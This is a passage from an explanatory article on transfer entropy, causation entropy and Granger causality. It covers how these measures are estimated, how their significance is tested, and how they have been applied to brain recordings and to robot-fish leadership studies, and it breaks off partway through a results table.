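In Granger's version, both regressions include the past of Z. Schreiber had already suggested conditioning on a known common driver in this way. Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, use the name causation entropy for a slightly more general form, in which the analyst chooses what to condition on and can leave out the target's own past. If the analyst conditions only on the target's past, causation entropy is ordinary transfer entropy.

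The half-bit example extends easily to a chain in which X acts on Z and Z acts on Y:

Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise

X and both noises are independent Gaussian series with variance 1. Each Y is then the X from two steps earlier plus two helpings of noise, with a total variance of 3. Knowing the last two X's reduces the error variance from 3 to 2, which gives a transfer entropy from X to Y of ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29 bits. (With a source history of one step it would be zero, since the relevant X is two steps old.) But someone who knows the previous Z is already down to an error variance of 1, and adding the X's leaves it there. In bits per step, with histories of two steps:

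| Link | Transfer entropy | Conditional on the third series |
|---|---|---|
| X→Z | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z→Y | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| X→Y | 0.29 | 0 |

Conditioning removes the indirect link and keeps both direct ones. The figure for Z→Y falls because 0.29 of its 0.79 bits came from X.

Sun and Bollt found the same pattern in simulations of three chaotic oscillators connected in a chain. The transfer entropy from the first to the last was positive, but it fell to about zero when they also conditioned on the middle one. A common driver can produce a similar false link. Suppose a root drives two series, A and B, and B drives a third, C, in a tree of Gaussian series with the same simple rules. A formula in Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, gives a transfer entropy of 0.13 bits from A to C, although neither acts on the other. Conditioning on B as well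 brings this to zero.

Sun and colleagues also proved that if the conditioning set contains every series that acts directly on the target, no other series adds information about the target, and that any direct cause missing from the set has positive causation entropy. An analyst can therefore search for the direct causes without conditioning on every series at once. The analyst starts with the most informative series, repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most further information until none contributes any, and then drops any series that later additions have made redundant. For target Y in the chain, the search picks Z with 0.79 bits, finds that X adds nothing more, and stops.

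The proof assumes that the next step depends only on the present one, that each direct cause has a detectable effect whatever else one knows, and that the analyst has recorded every relevant series. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and conditioning on the wrong series can also mislead. The zero in the chain's last row means that X influences Y only through Z, so changing X would still change Y two steps later.

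| Measure | Assumes | Conditions on | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed information rate | Stationary series | The target's whole past | Other series; the direction of same-instant coupling |
| Transfer entropy | Stationary series; long enough histories | The target's last k values | Other series; same-instant coupling; anything older than the histories |
| Granger causality | As for transfer entropy, with linear prediction | The target's last k values | As for transfer entropy, plus purely nonlinear effects |
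| Conditional transfer entropy (causation entropy) | As for transfer entropy, with all relevant series recorded | The recent past of the target and of chosen other series | Unrecorded series; same-instant coupling; influence that passes through the chosen series |

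## How are these quantities estimated, and when is a value significant?

The examples so far had known probabilities. An analyst with a recording has to estimate them, and the resulting value of directed information or transfer entropy is almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated series. If two people each toss a coin repeatedly, one person's heads will by chance follow the other's heads slightly more or less often than they follow tails, and the formula counts that difference as information.

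### Counting

For data with few possible values, the simplest method is to count how often each combination of target history, source history and next target value occurs, and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. The resulting estimate tends to be too high. A combination of histories that occurs only once has only one observed outcome, so the next value looks perfectly predictable. Adding the source's past spreads the same data over more combinations, so it seems to improve the prediction more than it does.

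Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, derived the distribution of the error. Suppose the target has a possible values, the source has b, and the analyst uses k steps of history for each. A prediction from both pasts needs a − 1 probabilities for each of the aᵏbᵏ joint histories. A prediction from the target's past alone needs a − 1 for each of aᵏ histories. The difference is

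d = (a − 1) aᵏ (bᵏ − 1)

If the true transfer entropy is zero and the recording has n steps, then 2n times the estimate, in nats, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of d squared standard Gaussian values). That distribution has an average of d, so the average estimate is

d / 2n nats = d / (2n ln 2) bits

For two binary series of 10,000 steps this gives:

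| Steps of history on each side | Joint histories | d | Approximate upward bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.00014 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 64 | 56 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 256 | 240 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 992 | 0.07 |

With five steps, the bias is larger than the weak backward flow of 0.04 bits in the earlier two-way loop. The formula is an approximation for long recordings, and it fails when there are too many possible histories. With seven steps it would give a bias of 1.17 bits, more than the entire entropy of a binary target. Directed information also includes the source's present value, which changes the last factor of d to bᵏ⁺¹ − 1, consistent with a result from Tsur and colleagues. At five steps this doubles the bias to about 0.15 bits.

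An analyst can subtract the expected bias, but the scatter around it remains. By the same formula, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.00014 bits with one step of history to 0.003 bits with five.

Recording many components at once has the same effect as a long history. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 samples of rows of random binary values. The entropy estimated by counting fell below the true entropy once each row had about eight values. The estimate levelled off near 10 bits, because 1,000 samples can contain at most 1,000 different patterns. Counting therefore suits series with very few possible values and a short, known memory.

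### Context-tree weighting

If the length of the memory is unknown, an analyst can use context-tree weighting, a method from data compression. It builds a tree of recent histories in which the root represents no history, the next level the last symbol, the level below that the last two, and so on. Each node predicts the next symbol from the symbols that have followed its history in the past. The algorithm mixes the predictions from short and long histories, giving more weight to those that have been accurate, so the analyst has to choose only a maximum depth.

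*Universal Estimation of Directed Information* builds one tree for the target and another for the pair, then subtracts the two entropies. In one test, a binary series changed value with probability 0.1 at each step, and a second series copied it with a 40% error rate. The directed information from the copy to the original is about 0.01 bits per step, and the estimate came closer to this value as the recording grew from 10,000 to a million steps. The paper also proposes detecting feedback by comparing estimates of mutual and directed information.

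The running time grows only in proportion to the recording's length and the tree's depth, but the tree's size can grow exponentially with depth. Two binary series have four possible symbol pairs, so a tree of depth five has up to 1,024 contexts at its lowest level. According to Tsur and colleagues, no estimator's error can in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of steps. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

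### Nearest neighbours

Sorting continuous values, such as voltages and positions, into bins wastes data, and Barnett and Bossomaier warn that the resulting estimate may not approach the true value steadily. The usual alternative is the method of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (KSG), which compares each moment in the recording with the moments most like it.

Suppose that 100 other moments had a similar target past, and that in 20 of them the target then took a similar next value. Ten of the 100 also had a similar source past, and four of those ten led to a similar next value. Matching the source raises the share from 20% to 40%, which contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The estimate is the average of such contributions over all moments:

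T = ψ(K) + average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) − ψ(n₂ + 1) − ψ(n₃ + 1)]

in nats. K is the number of full matches, here 4, and the analyst chooses it in advance. "Similar" then means as close as the Kth nearest neighbour. The counts n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the moments that match in target past (100), in target past and next value (20), and in both pasts (10). The function ψ, the digamma function, is close to the natural logarithm but corrects for small counts. A smaller K reduces the bias and increases the scatter, as *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) explains.

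KSG works well when each moment has few coordinates. Five steps of history from each series already give eleven, and Tsur and colleagues put the limit for fast neighbour searches at about ten. Beyond that, even the nearest neighbours are usually too far away to be good matches.

### Neural estimators

Neural estimators replace counts and neighbours with trained networks. Most rely on the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the divergence D(P‖Q), a measure of how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

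D(P‖Q) = max over f of { average of f under P − ln(average of eᶠ under Q) }

The directed information neural estimator (DINE) uses a neural network as f. One network is trained to score the target's real next values higher than random values, using the pasts of both series. A second network is trained to do the same using only the target's past. Each network yields a divergence, and the difference between the two divergences is the directed information rate. Both networks are recurrent, which means they process a series step by step and carry a memory forward. DINE's estimate approaches the true value as the recording gets longer, but its accuracy is not guaranteed for a recording of any given length.

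*TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) replaced the recurrent networks with transformers, which weight all steps within a fixed window by relevance. The paper tested the method on noisy channels of known capacity, using another network that learned to generate the best input. TREET and DINE both came close to the known values across a range of noise levels, though errors grew with the number of dimensions. When the noise depended on an event 100 steps earlier, TREET concentrated its weights on that step, provided the window was long enough.

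Estimators based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula can need exponentially more data as the information grows. They also subtract two separately learned quantities, so errors can make the result negative. In *TENDE*, Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025) instead use diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove added noise. The network cleans a noisy target value twice, once using the pasts of both source and target and once using only the target's past. A suitably weighted average of the squared difference between the two results gives the transfer entropy, so the estimate can't be negative. They tested this on a linear Gaussian process and on one where the source acts only while the target's last value is above a threshold. With 10,000 samples, TENDE's estimates stayed close to the known values even after they added irrelevant noise dimensions, while TREET's scattered widely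 and sometimes fell below zero.

Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026), in *ATEMPO*, extended the diffusion approach so that a single network covers every combination of history lengths and every position in the recording. Other methods need a new fit for each combination. The first column of results below is the average error on simulated series with known transfer entropy. The others show how often each method found the right delay in three simulated systems where the delay changed from two steps to five halfway through 8,000 steps:

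| Estimator | Error in transfer entropy | Right delay, windows of 1,000 steps | Right delay, windows of 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 56% | 92% | 68% |
| MINE (Donsker–Varadhan) | 12% | 92% | 32% |
| TENDE | 16% | 88% | 11% |
| ATEMPO | 8% | 100% | 100% |

ATEMPO, in the last row, trained on the whole recording, while the other methods had only the data in each window, so its results aren't directly comparable with theirs. Among the methods limited to 125 steps, the nearest-neighbour method was best at finding the delay, though it estimated the amount poorly. It may still be the better choice for a short recording where only direction and delay matter.

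The rankings also depend on who designs the benchmark. TENDE outperformed MINE in the benchmarks of Galeano Muñoz and colleagues, but it has the larger error here. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated systems were roughly Gaussian, with only one informative dimension.

In real recordings, even the direction of the larger transfer can be uncertain. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues reanalysed the sleep recording that Schreiber used and found two to three times as much transfer from breathing to heart rate as in the other direction. They cite Schreiber as agreeing, but he found more transfer from heart rate to breathing. The two analyses used different estimators and history lengths, and either could explain the reversal. The error bars in the newer analysis show only the variation between five training runs.

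Some neural methods learn to reproduce the output of another estimator. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (Finnigan, 2026) trains a network on transfer entropy values computed from brain recordings and reports a correlation of 0.99 between the network's output and those values. This correlation measures how closely the network reproduces the original estimates, including any errors in them.

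### Choosing histories and delays

A target history that is too short can create a false influence, and one that is too long increases bias and scatter. A common compromise is to fit models with different history lengths and penalise each extra parameter. Tsur and colleagues describe a penalty of (ln n)/2n per parameter in a model of nerve impulses, so a longer history is worth including only if it improves the average prediction by more than the added penalty. TRENTOOL, a toolkit for brain recordings, automates the choice of both history and delay, according to *JIDT* (2014).

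To find a delay, the analyst can lengthen the source history one step at a time and record what each step adds:

gain from step k = T(k steps of source history) − T(k − 1 steps)

In the earlier chain from X through Z to Y, the first two gains from X to Y are 0 and 0.29 bits, so the delay is two steps.

Andrews and colleagues did this for five weather variables over the preceding 336 hours and found peaks at 24-hour intervals, as expected from the daily cycle. In a test on 300 stations, using the selected delays as inputs cut a forecasting model's error by 6.1% compared with the default inputs. Randomly chosen delays cut it by 3.0%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on finding the right delays.

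### Testing against surrogate data

A permutation test estimates how large a value chance alone could produce. The analyst makes surrogate data by breaking the link between source and target, for example by shifting the whole source series by a random number of steps. The analyst then recomputes the transfer entropy with the same settings. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of chance values. If 12 of 999 surrogates reach at least the original value, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

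The surrogates should keep the source's pattern over time, because a slowly changing series can match another by chance more easily than a scrambled one. Estimates from the surrogates have roughly the same bias as the original estimate, so the test works even without a formula for the bias. If the analyst picked the delay with the largest value, they must repeat that search on each surrogate. The test assumes stationary series, which a learning agent doesn't produce. A significant value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a hidden common cause could still produce it.

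For the counting estimate, the chi-square distribution gives a significance threshold without surrogates. With two binary series of 10,000 steps and a 5% test, the estimate has to exceed about 0.0004 bits with one step of history and 0.077 bits with five. An estimate of 0.07 bits would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a link if one step of history were used, but ordinary noise with five.

### Many pairs

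Fifty components form 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. If no component influences another, testing each pair at the 5% level still produces about 120 links. If 100 links are real and the tests detect them all, more than half of the detected links are false.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00002 per pair. A permutation test needs at least about 49,000 surrogates per pair to produce a p-value that small, or about 120 million estimates for the whole network. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) mentions a study with 190,000 permutations.

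*IDTxl* (Wollstadt, Lizier and colleagues, 2018), which introduced an open-source toolkit, describes other drawbacks of testing pairs separately. Pairwise tests pick up indirect links as well as direct ones, and they can miss synergy, which is information that two sources carry only jointly. For example, if a target is 1 exactly when two coins differ, one coin alone gives no information about the target, but the two together determine it.

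IDTxl builds a set of sources for each target by adding and then pruning candidates, much like the search of Sun and colleagues. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm, which first selects the most useful past values of the target. It then treats each past value of each other series as a separate candidate, so the search also finds the delays. Significance tests determine when the algorithm stops adding candidates and which ones it drops, and a final test covers the remaining source values together.

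When a search tests many candidates, the best one will often look good by chance. With 20 independent useless candidates, testing each at the 5% level would accept at least one 64% of the time. IDTxl therefore compares the best candidate with the highest value among the surrogates of all candidates. Adding sources one at a time helps to find synergy once the search has selected one of the partners, but it can't find the two coins, because neither passes the test alone.

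Novelli and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated random networks of up to 100 nodes, with both linear and nonlinear dynamics. Earlier tests of comparable methods used at most ten nodes and about 500 samples. With 10,000 samples, average precision (the share of reported links that are real), recall (the share of real links found) and specificity (the share of absent links correctly left out) all exceeded 98%. Precision is the most informative of these measures. A network of 100 nodes has 9,900 ordered pairs, so if few of them are linked, 98% specificity would still allow nearly 200 false links. Accuracy was lower with shorter recordings. The simulated networks were also stationary and had no unrecorded nodes.

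## What have these measures shown about brains?

Unlike Novelli and colleagues' simulations, a brain recording almost always leaves out most of the neurons that matter. Neuroscientists still use directed information, transfer entropy and Granger causality, mainly for exploration when they have plenty of recordings but little idea which parts of the brain act on which. They distinguish functional connectivity (statistical dependence between signals) from effective connectivity (the mechanism that produces the signals). Researchers disagree about whether transfer entropy measures functional or effective connectivity, and this affects what counts as a successful test.

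### Spikes in motor cortex

Neurons signal mostly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, so the record of one neuron is a series of ones and zeros. Quinn, Coleman and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating the directed information to infer causal relationships*, fitted two models of each neuron's firing. The fuller one is

log(firing rate of Y) = constant + Σ αⱼ · (Y's spike j steps ago) + Σ βₖ · (X's recent spikes)

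and the other leaves out X. The directed information from X to Y is the improvement in fit per time step. A penalty for extra parameters decides how many of X's past steps to include. If the best number is zero, the estimate is exactly zero, which almost never happens with simple counting. Quinn and colleagues then divided each estimate by the receiving neuron's entropy, to get the share of its uncertainty that the other neuron's spikes remove.

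The first test used six simulated neurons with six direct links out of a possible 30. In all 20 runs, the pairwise estimates detected the six links, along with eight indirect ones. Conditioning on other neurons removed most of the indirect links. Only the six real links remained in nine runs, while one or two false links also remained in the other eleven, with estimates much smaller than their margins of error. The test was easy in one respect, because the simulated neurons followed the same kind of model that the estimator fits.

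The real data came from the arm area of a macaque's motor cortex, recorded with 100 electrodes while the monkey moved a cursor to targets. To save computing time, Quinn and colleagues kept the 37 most active of 115 neurons and the first 500 seconds of an hour's recording. Most of the influences they detected removed only 0.1% to 1% of the receiving neuron's uncertainty, compared with about 40% and 90% for two of the simulated links. They point out that a real neuron may have many neighbours that each contribute a little, and that two neurons may be linked only through unrecorded ones. They checked only six groups of three neurons for indirect links, and dropped one link each from three of those groups.

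Nobody knew the true wiring, so Quinn and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation. Many of the links lay along one diagonal of the electrode array, and earlier work had found waves of electrical activity travelling through motor cortex. The researchers call the result promising because the diagonal might correspond to the path of these waves. This support is fairly weak because links ran both ways along the diagonal, so they don't show which way a wave travelled. A passing wave could also make neurons fire one after another without any of them acting on the next.

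### Magnetic fields outside the head

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, with millisecond precision, the faint magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce outside the skull. In *Transfer entropy*, Raul Vicente, Michael Wibral and colleagues proposed transfer entropy as a test for links in MEG data because it needs no model of the interaction and can detect nonlinear effects. *Time-Delayed Mutual Information of the Phase as a Measure of Functional Connectivity* reports that they tried it on artificially mixed signals and on MEG recordings of people lifting a finger at their own pace.

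Every MEG sensor picks up several sources in the brain at the same instant, and this mixing can produce false links between sensors. Suppose two sensors both record one source, whose value is 0.9 times its previous value plus a new random shock, with an overall variance of 1. The sensors add noise with variances of 0.1 and 1. With one step of history, transfer entropy is 0.17 bits from the cleaner sensor to the noisier one and 0.01 bits in the other direction. An analyst would see a strong one-way link between two places on the scalp, even though both sensors are recording the same source.

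*Using transfer entropy to measure the patterns of information flow though cortex*, a conference poster on MEG recordings from a visual reaction task, identifies the mixing of brain signals at each sensor as a problem for any analysis that uses the sensor data directly. In *Transfer entropy in magnetoencephalographic data*, Wibral, Rahm and colleagues (2011) therefore combined transfer entropy with beamforming, which uses all the sensors together to estimate activity at chosen places in the brain. Beamforming reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it. *TRENTOOL*, by Lindner, Vicente and colleagues, presents the group's methods as an open-source toolkit of the same name.

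### Checks by drug, injury, stimulation and wiring

A stronger test compares the inferred flow with something the researchers did to the brain or already know about it.

*Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the anaesthetic propofol to 16 people while recording from scalp electrodes. Average Granger causality between the electrodes fell abruptly when the people stopped responding. Leaving out six people with visibly faulty recordings didn't change the shape of the average curve, though it's unclear whether the pattern holds for individuals. With the drug, researchers know when something should change, but they have no independent evidence about the direction of influence. The researchers suggest that "Granger precedence" might be a more accurate name for what they measured.

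An injury to one side of the brain provides a closer test of direction. *Spreading depolarization drives distant connectivity changes in the focally injured cortex* (2026) studied rats in which a one-sided injury set off a spreading depolarization, a slow wave in which neurons lose their electrical charge and fall silent. Before the wave, transfer entropy between the two somatosensory areas, which process touch, was the same in both directions. After it ended, transfer entropy rose significantly only from the healthy hemisphere to the injured one. In the retrosplenial cortex, it rose in both directions.

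The one-way rise fits the known site of the damage and could mean that the healthy side had begun to drive the injured side more strongly. But transfer entropy also rises when a target's own past becomes less predictive of its future, and an injury could well have that effect even if the incoming signals stayed the same. The sample also seems to have been small, because one recording was enough to interrupt the period of significant increase.

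*Whole-brain millisecond-scale effective connectivity of auditory and visual naming* (2026) compares the transfer entropy leaving each cortical region with the probability that electrical stimulation there produces a particular symptom. It does the same for incoming transfer entropy. The researchers repeated the comparisons for 500 short time bins, so a correlation had to reach a p-value of 0.0001 to count as significant. A positive correlation would show that strong flow occurs in regions where stimulation disturbs behaviour. It would not confirm where the signals go, because a symptom doesn't reveal which other region the stimulated one acted on.

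*Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks* (2025) compares inferred links with actual wiring in networks of the kind that biologists grow in a dish, using 600 seconds of activity in 10-millisecond steps. A link from one neuron to another counted as real if its transfer entropy was at least two standard deviations above the average for all links out of the first neuron and into the second. This rule finds links that stand out from their neighbours, but it doesn't test whether chance could explain them. The calculation also included activity within the same time step, which has no observable direction.

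A wiring diagram can't always show the direction of influence either. *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* (2012) studied model circuits in which areas with symmetrical connections can settle into a state where one leads and the other follows. Transfer entropy correctly identifies the leader, and the paper concludes that the measure follows a circuit's dynamics. A wiring diagram can therefore rule out a direct link between unconnected areas, but it can't show that a measured imbalance between connected areas is wrong.

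### Simulated brain scans

These measures are harder to apply to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) than to MEG, because fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. A scanner also typically takes one image every second or two, while neurons affect one another within milliseconds.

Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford tested how well many methods recover a network's connections under these conditions. They used the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, published in 2011, which consists of 28 simulations of fMRI data from known networks. The example on its web page has 50 artificial subjects. The simulations varied the network, the length and type of scan, and the faults in the data.

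Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, performed very poorly. Several methods that ignore time order did well at finding connections. One was partial correlation, which measures how closely two regions vary together after accounting for the other regions. The direction of a connection was harder to recover than its existence, and the method that did reasonably well at it, Patel's τ, doesn't use time lags. Choosing regions poorly did the most damage. If their boundaries don't match the functional areas, for instance because they come from an anatomical atlas, the estimated network becomes unreliable whatever the method.

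The usual, though incomplete, explanation for the failure of lags is that blood responds at different speeds in different regions. If region A acts on region B but A's blood response is a second slower, the scan shows B changing first. *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) describes the blood response as a slow filter that makes standard regression models fit badly. It cites a 2013 paper by Seth, Chorley and Barnett, which found that Granger causality survives such filtering in principle but not slow sampling. On that account, a much faster scanner would help, but a better statistical model of the blood response would not be enough.

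### A chip with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours.

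For the Granger analysis, they averaged the switching activity within five parts of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, and conditioned on the other parts. The analysis correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect. It also correctly showed that the decoders, which interpret instructions, affect the status bits. But it wrongly showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*. Someone without the circuit diagram could not have told which results were right.

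The chip was in some ways an unfair test. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive. The processor is deterministic, whereas Granger's definition depends on prediction errors that another series can reduce. A shared clock also times the whole chip. But averaged signals and shared rhythms are common in brain recordings too, so the choice of a chip can't fully explain the methods' mistakes.

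Interventions didn't lead to understanding either. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. The loss of 1,560 of them stopped all three games, and the loss of 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needs while starting up and another doesn't. It would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly identified an effect of each transistor on each game, but it couldn't show what the transistor was for. Even an accurate map of information flow has the same limitation.

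### Two regressions or one

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon, of Massachusetts General Hospital, published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience that drew several replies. They objected to how Granger causality is calculated and how its results are interpreted.

The complaint about calculation concerns the two regressions in Granger's test. The regression that includes the source may need only a few past steps. The one that leaves it out has to use the target's own past to make up for the missing source, which can take infinitely many steps. This is why stopping after one past value of the target overstated the transfer entropy in the earlier example where the source had a memory. Adding more past steps reduces this bias but makes the estimate erratic. *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, showed that when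 analysts break the result down by frequency, as they often do with brain rhythms, fitting the two regressions separately can produce false peaks and even negative values, which are impossible for the true quantity.

In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) repeated the simulation behind Stokes and Purdon's complaint. It has three nodes that oscillate at 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second, with the first acting on the second and the second on the third. Across 100 runs, the results of separate fits were strongly biased with three past steps and varied greatly with 20, which confirmed Stokes and Purdon's criticism of the method they tested.

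The remedy is to fit only the full model and calculate from it how large the error would be without the source. A state-space model, in which hidden variables summarize the system's past, makes this calculation exact. When Faes and colleagues used one, the estimates closely followed the true values and were negligible for the absent link from the third node to the first. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, ran the same system 10,000 times with 500 observations each and obtained no negative values and none of the exaggerated bias. Some upward bias remains, but surrogate data can correct it.

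Stokes and Purdon accepted that this solves the problem (*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, 2017). They regretted having missed earlier papers on the state-space method, and withdrew a statement that a widely used toolbox by Barnett and Seth relied on separate fits. They also said that many analysts still fit two models without knowing the risk, and Faes and colleagues agreed that the older method remains in use. Barnett and colleagues said that researchers had recognised the problem by 2006 and had published sound remedies before the thesis appeared. This dispute is about credit, and nobody in the exchange defends separate fits.

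### "Effect, not mechanism"

The complaint about meaning is harder to resolve. Granger causality doesn't depend on how the receiver behaves by itself. In another simulation by Stokes and Purdon, a node that oscillates at 50 cycles per second drives a second node, whose own rhythm is 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second. The Granger values at every frequency are the same in all three cases.

The earlier half-bit example shows why. There each Y was the previous X plus noise, both with variance 1. Now let Y also keep a share a of its own previous value:

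Yₜ = a·Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₋₁ + noise

An observer who knows Y's past can subtract a·Yₜ₋₁ exactly, so the error variance is still 2 without X and 1 with it, and transfer entropy is half a bit whatever the value of a. But the effect of changing X depends heavily on a. Raising X by one unit for a single step raises Y by one unit for a single step if a is zero. If a is 0.9, the effect dies away slowly and adds up to ten units over time.

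Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious flaw for neuroscience, where researchers usually want to explain a particular response, such as why a region oscillates at 10 cycles per second. Barnett and colleagues answer that explaining a response is a question about mechanism, for which they recommend dynamic causal modelling. That method compares explicit models of a circuit, but it can choose only among the hypotheses that researchers supply. Granger causality measures information flow and suits the earlier stage, before anyone has a good hypothesis.

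Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, had made the same defence against a different critic, who wanted a measure that reflects the coefficients in the equations. Their best argument is that recording the source in millivolts rather than volts makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller but doesn't change its value for prediction. A measure of predictive value therefore can't also reflect the coefficients.

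The argument succeeds against coefficients, but "effect" is a misleading word for what Granger causality measures, which is a change in the observer's prediction errors. Barrett and Barnett discuss a case in which the target's past completely determines the source. Granger causality from source to target is then zero, and they say that the source has no independent influence. Yet the source still appears in the target's equation, and changing it from outside would change the target. The same is true of the sender in the two-way loop described earlier, who perfectly copies earlier arrivals.

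Faes and colleagues offer a practical compromise for two linked signals. They use a related measure, directed coherence, which gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. Multiplying by the receiver's total power gives an absolute amount:

power due to sender = receiver's power × directed coherence

In the simulation with three receivers, the share is the same for all three, but the absolute amount differs because each receiver amplifies a different frequency. Reporting both restores much of what Stokes and Purdon found missing, provided the linear model fits the data.

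Stokes and Purdon also predicted that investigators would interpret "directed information flow" as mechanism, whatever the theorists intended, and complained that many papers don't publish the fitted model. Barnett and colleagues consider the complaint a misunderstanding, because the regression is a generic tool for estimating information flow and isn't meant to describe a circuit. They are right about its purpose, but readers still need to see the model to judge whether it fits, because a poor fit also makes the estimate of information flow wrong.

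### Current practice

The dispute changed the recommended calculation more than how people use the results. Granger analysis of fMRI remains common in psychiatry. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a review from 2025, lists as an advantage that the method makes no assumptions, but also says that it assumes stationarity and linearity. The review also notes doubts about time order in blood signals and proposals to combine the method with dynamic causal modelling. Participants at *Brainhack Rome 2025* built a toolbox for transfer entropy in fMRI and applied it to a circuit of the prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus. Transfer entropy doesn't require linearity, but it depends on time order as much as Granger causality does, so the poor results for lag-based methods in the Oxford simulations are a reason for caution here too.

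These measures work better on electrical and magnetic recordings, which are fast enough to show the order of events. Fitting a single model removes the avoidable bias, but Barnett and colleagues still list changing statistics, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise and sampling rates as open problems.

Noise is a particular concern when comparing patients with healthy people. Tsur and colleagues mention telling healthy from diseased brain areas as one use of directed information. In the half-bit example, doubling the variance of the noise in Y lowers the transfer entropy from 0.5 to 0.29 bits, although X acts on Y as before. A lower value in patients could therefore reflect either a weaker connection or an unchanged connection into a noisier region.

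## What have they shown about animal groups and ecosystems?

Researchers who study animal behaviour can sometimes check an inferred direction of influence against a known one, because they can replace one animal with a robot and decide beforehand whether it leads or follows. Neuroscientists can rarely make such a check. Ecologists ask similar questions about whole populations, such as whether predators or sea temperature drive the number of fish.

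In studies of animal groups, a "leader" is usually the animal whose past helps more to predict another's movements than the other way round. Porfiri (2018), in *Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy*, recommends measuring this by the difference between the two directions:

net transfer entropy = T(A→B) − T(B→A)

If the result is positive, A leads. A leader in this sense need not intend to lead, and may not want to be followed. Porfiri gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle, where sometimes the predator's movements determine the prey's and sometimes the reverse. When the gazelle zigzags and the cheetah follows, the gazelle is the leader.

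### Robots that lead and follow

*Information Flow in Animal-Robot Interactions* (Butail, Ladu and colleagues, 2014) tested whether transfer entropy could identify a known leader. A zebrafish swam for five minutes next to a compartment in which a robotic arm moved a painted plastic replica along a fixed figure of eight. The fish could not affect the replica, so any real influence had to run from replica to fish. In ten trials, transfer entropy was significantly higher from replica to fish than from fish to replica (p = 0.007). In nine trials with a second live fish instead of the replica, transfer entropy did not differ significantly between the two directions (p = 0.193).

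Transfer entropy identified the right leader, but the amounts are less trustworthy. In one trial that Porfiri reports, it was 0.64 bits from replica to fish and 0.36 bits from fish to replica, although the true fish-to-replica value was zero. Part of this false flow probably comes from the upward bias of estimating transfer entropy from counts. The analysis sorted positions into seven bins, which gives 343 combinations of past and next values, but each trial had only 150 time steps. When the researchers paired the fish with artificial replica paths that had the same rhythm but different timing, they still measured an average of 0.25 bits from replica to fish.

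The short history may also have contributed to the reverse flow. The replica's last position doesn't show which way it was moving, but a fish following it can give a clue to the direction. Porfiri therefore expects a longer history to reduce this flow.

The direction also depended on the sampling rate. The main analysis used one position every two seconds, based partly on how fast zebrafish swim. In the one trial where Butail and colleagues varied this interval, the direction reversed below half a second, possibly because of correlated noise in the two tracks. An analyst who used every frame of that film and didn't know which track was the robot's would have picked the wrong leader.

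Kim, Ruberto and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus*, built a replica that could also follow. Two cameras tracked the fish, and a computer sent the robot a new command every half second. On some axes the replica followed the fish, and on the others it replayed the recorded path of a live fish. The fish could therefore lead on one axis while the replica led on another. The table shows the true leader on each axis and the p-value for net transfer entropy in that direction, with ten trials per row:

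| Where the replica followed the fish | Leader across the tank | Leader up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Replica (0.012) | Replica (0.010) |
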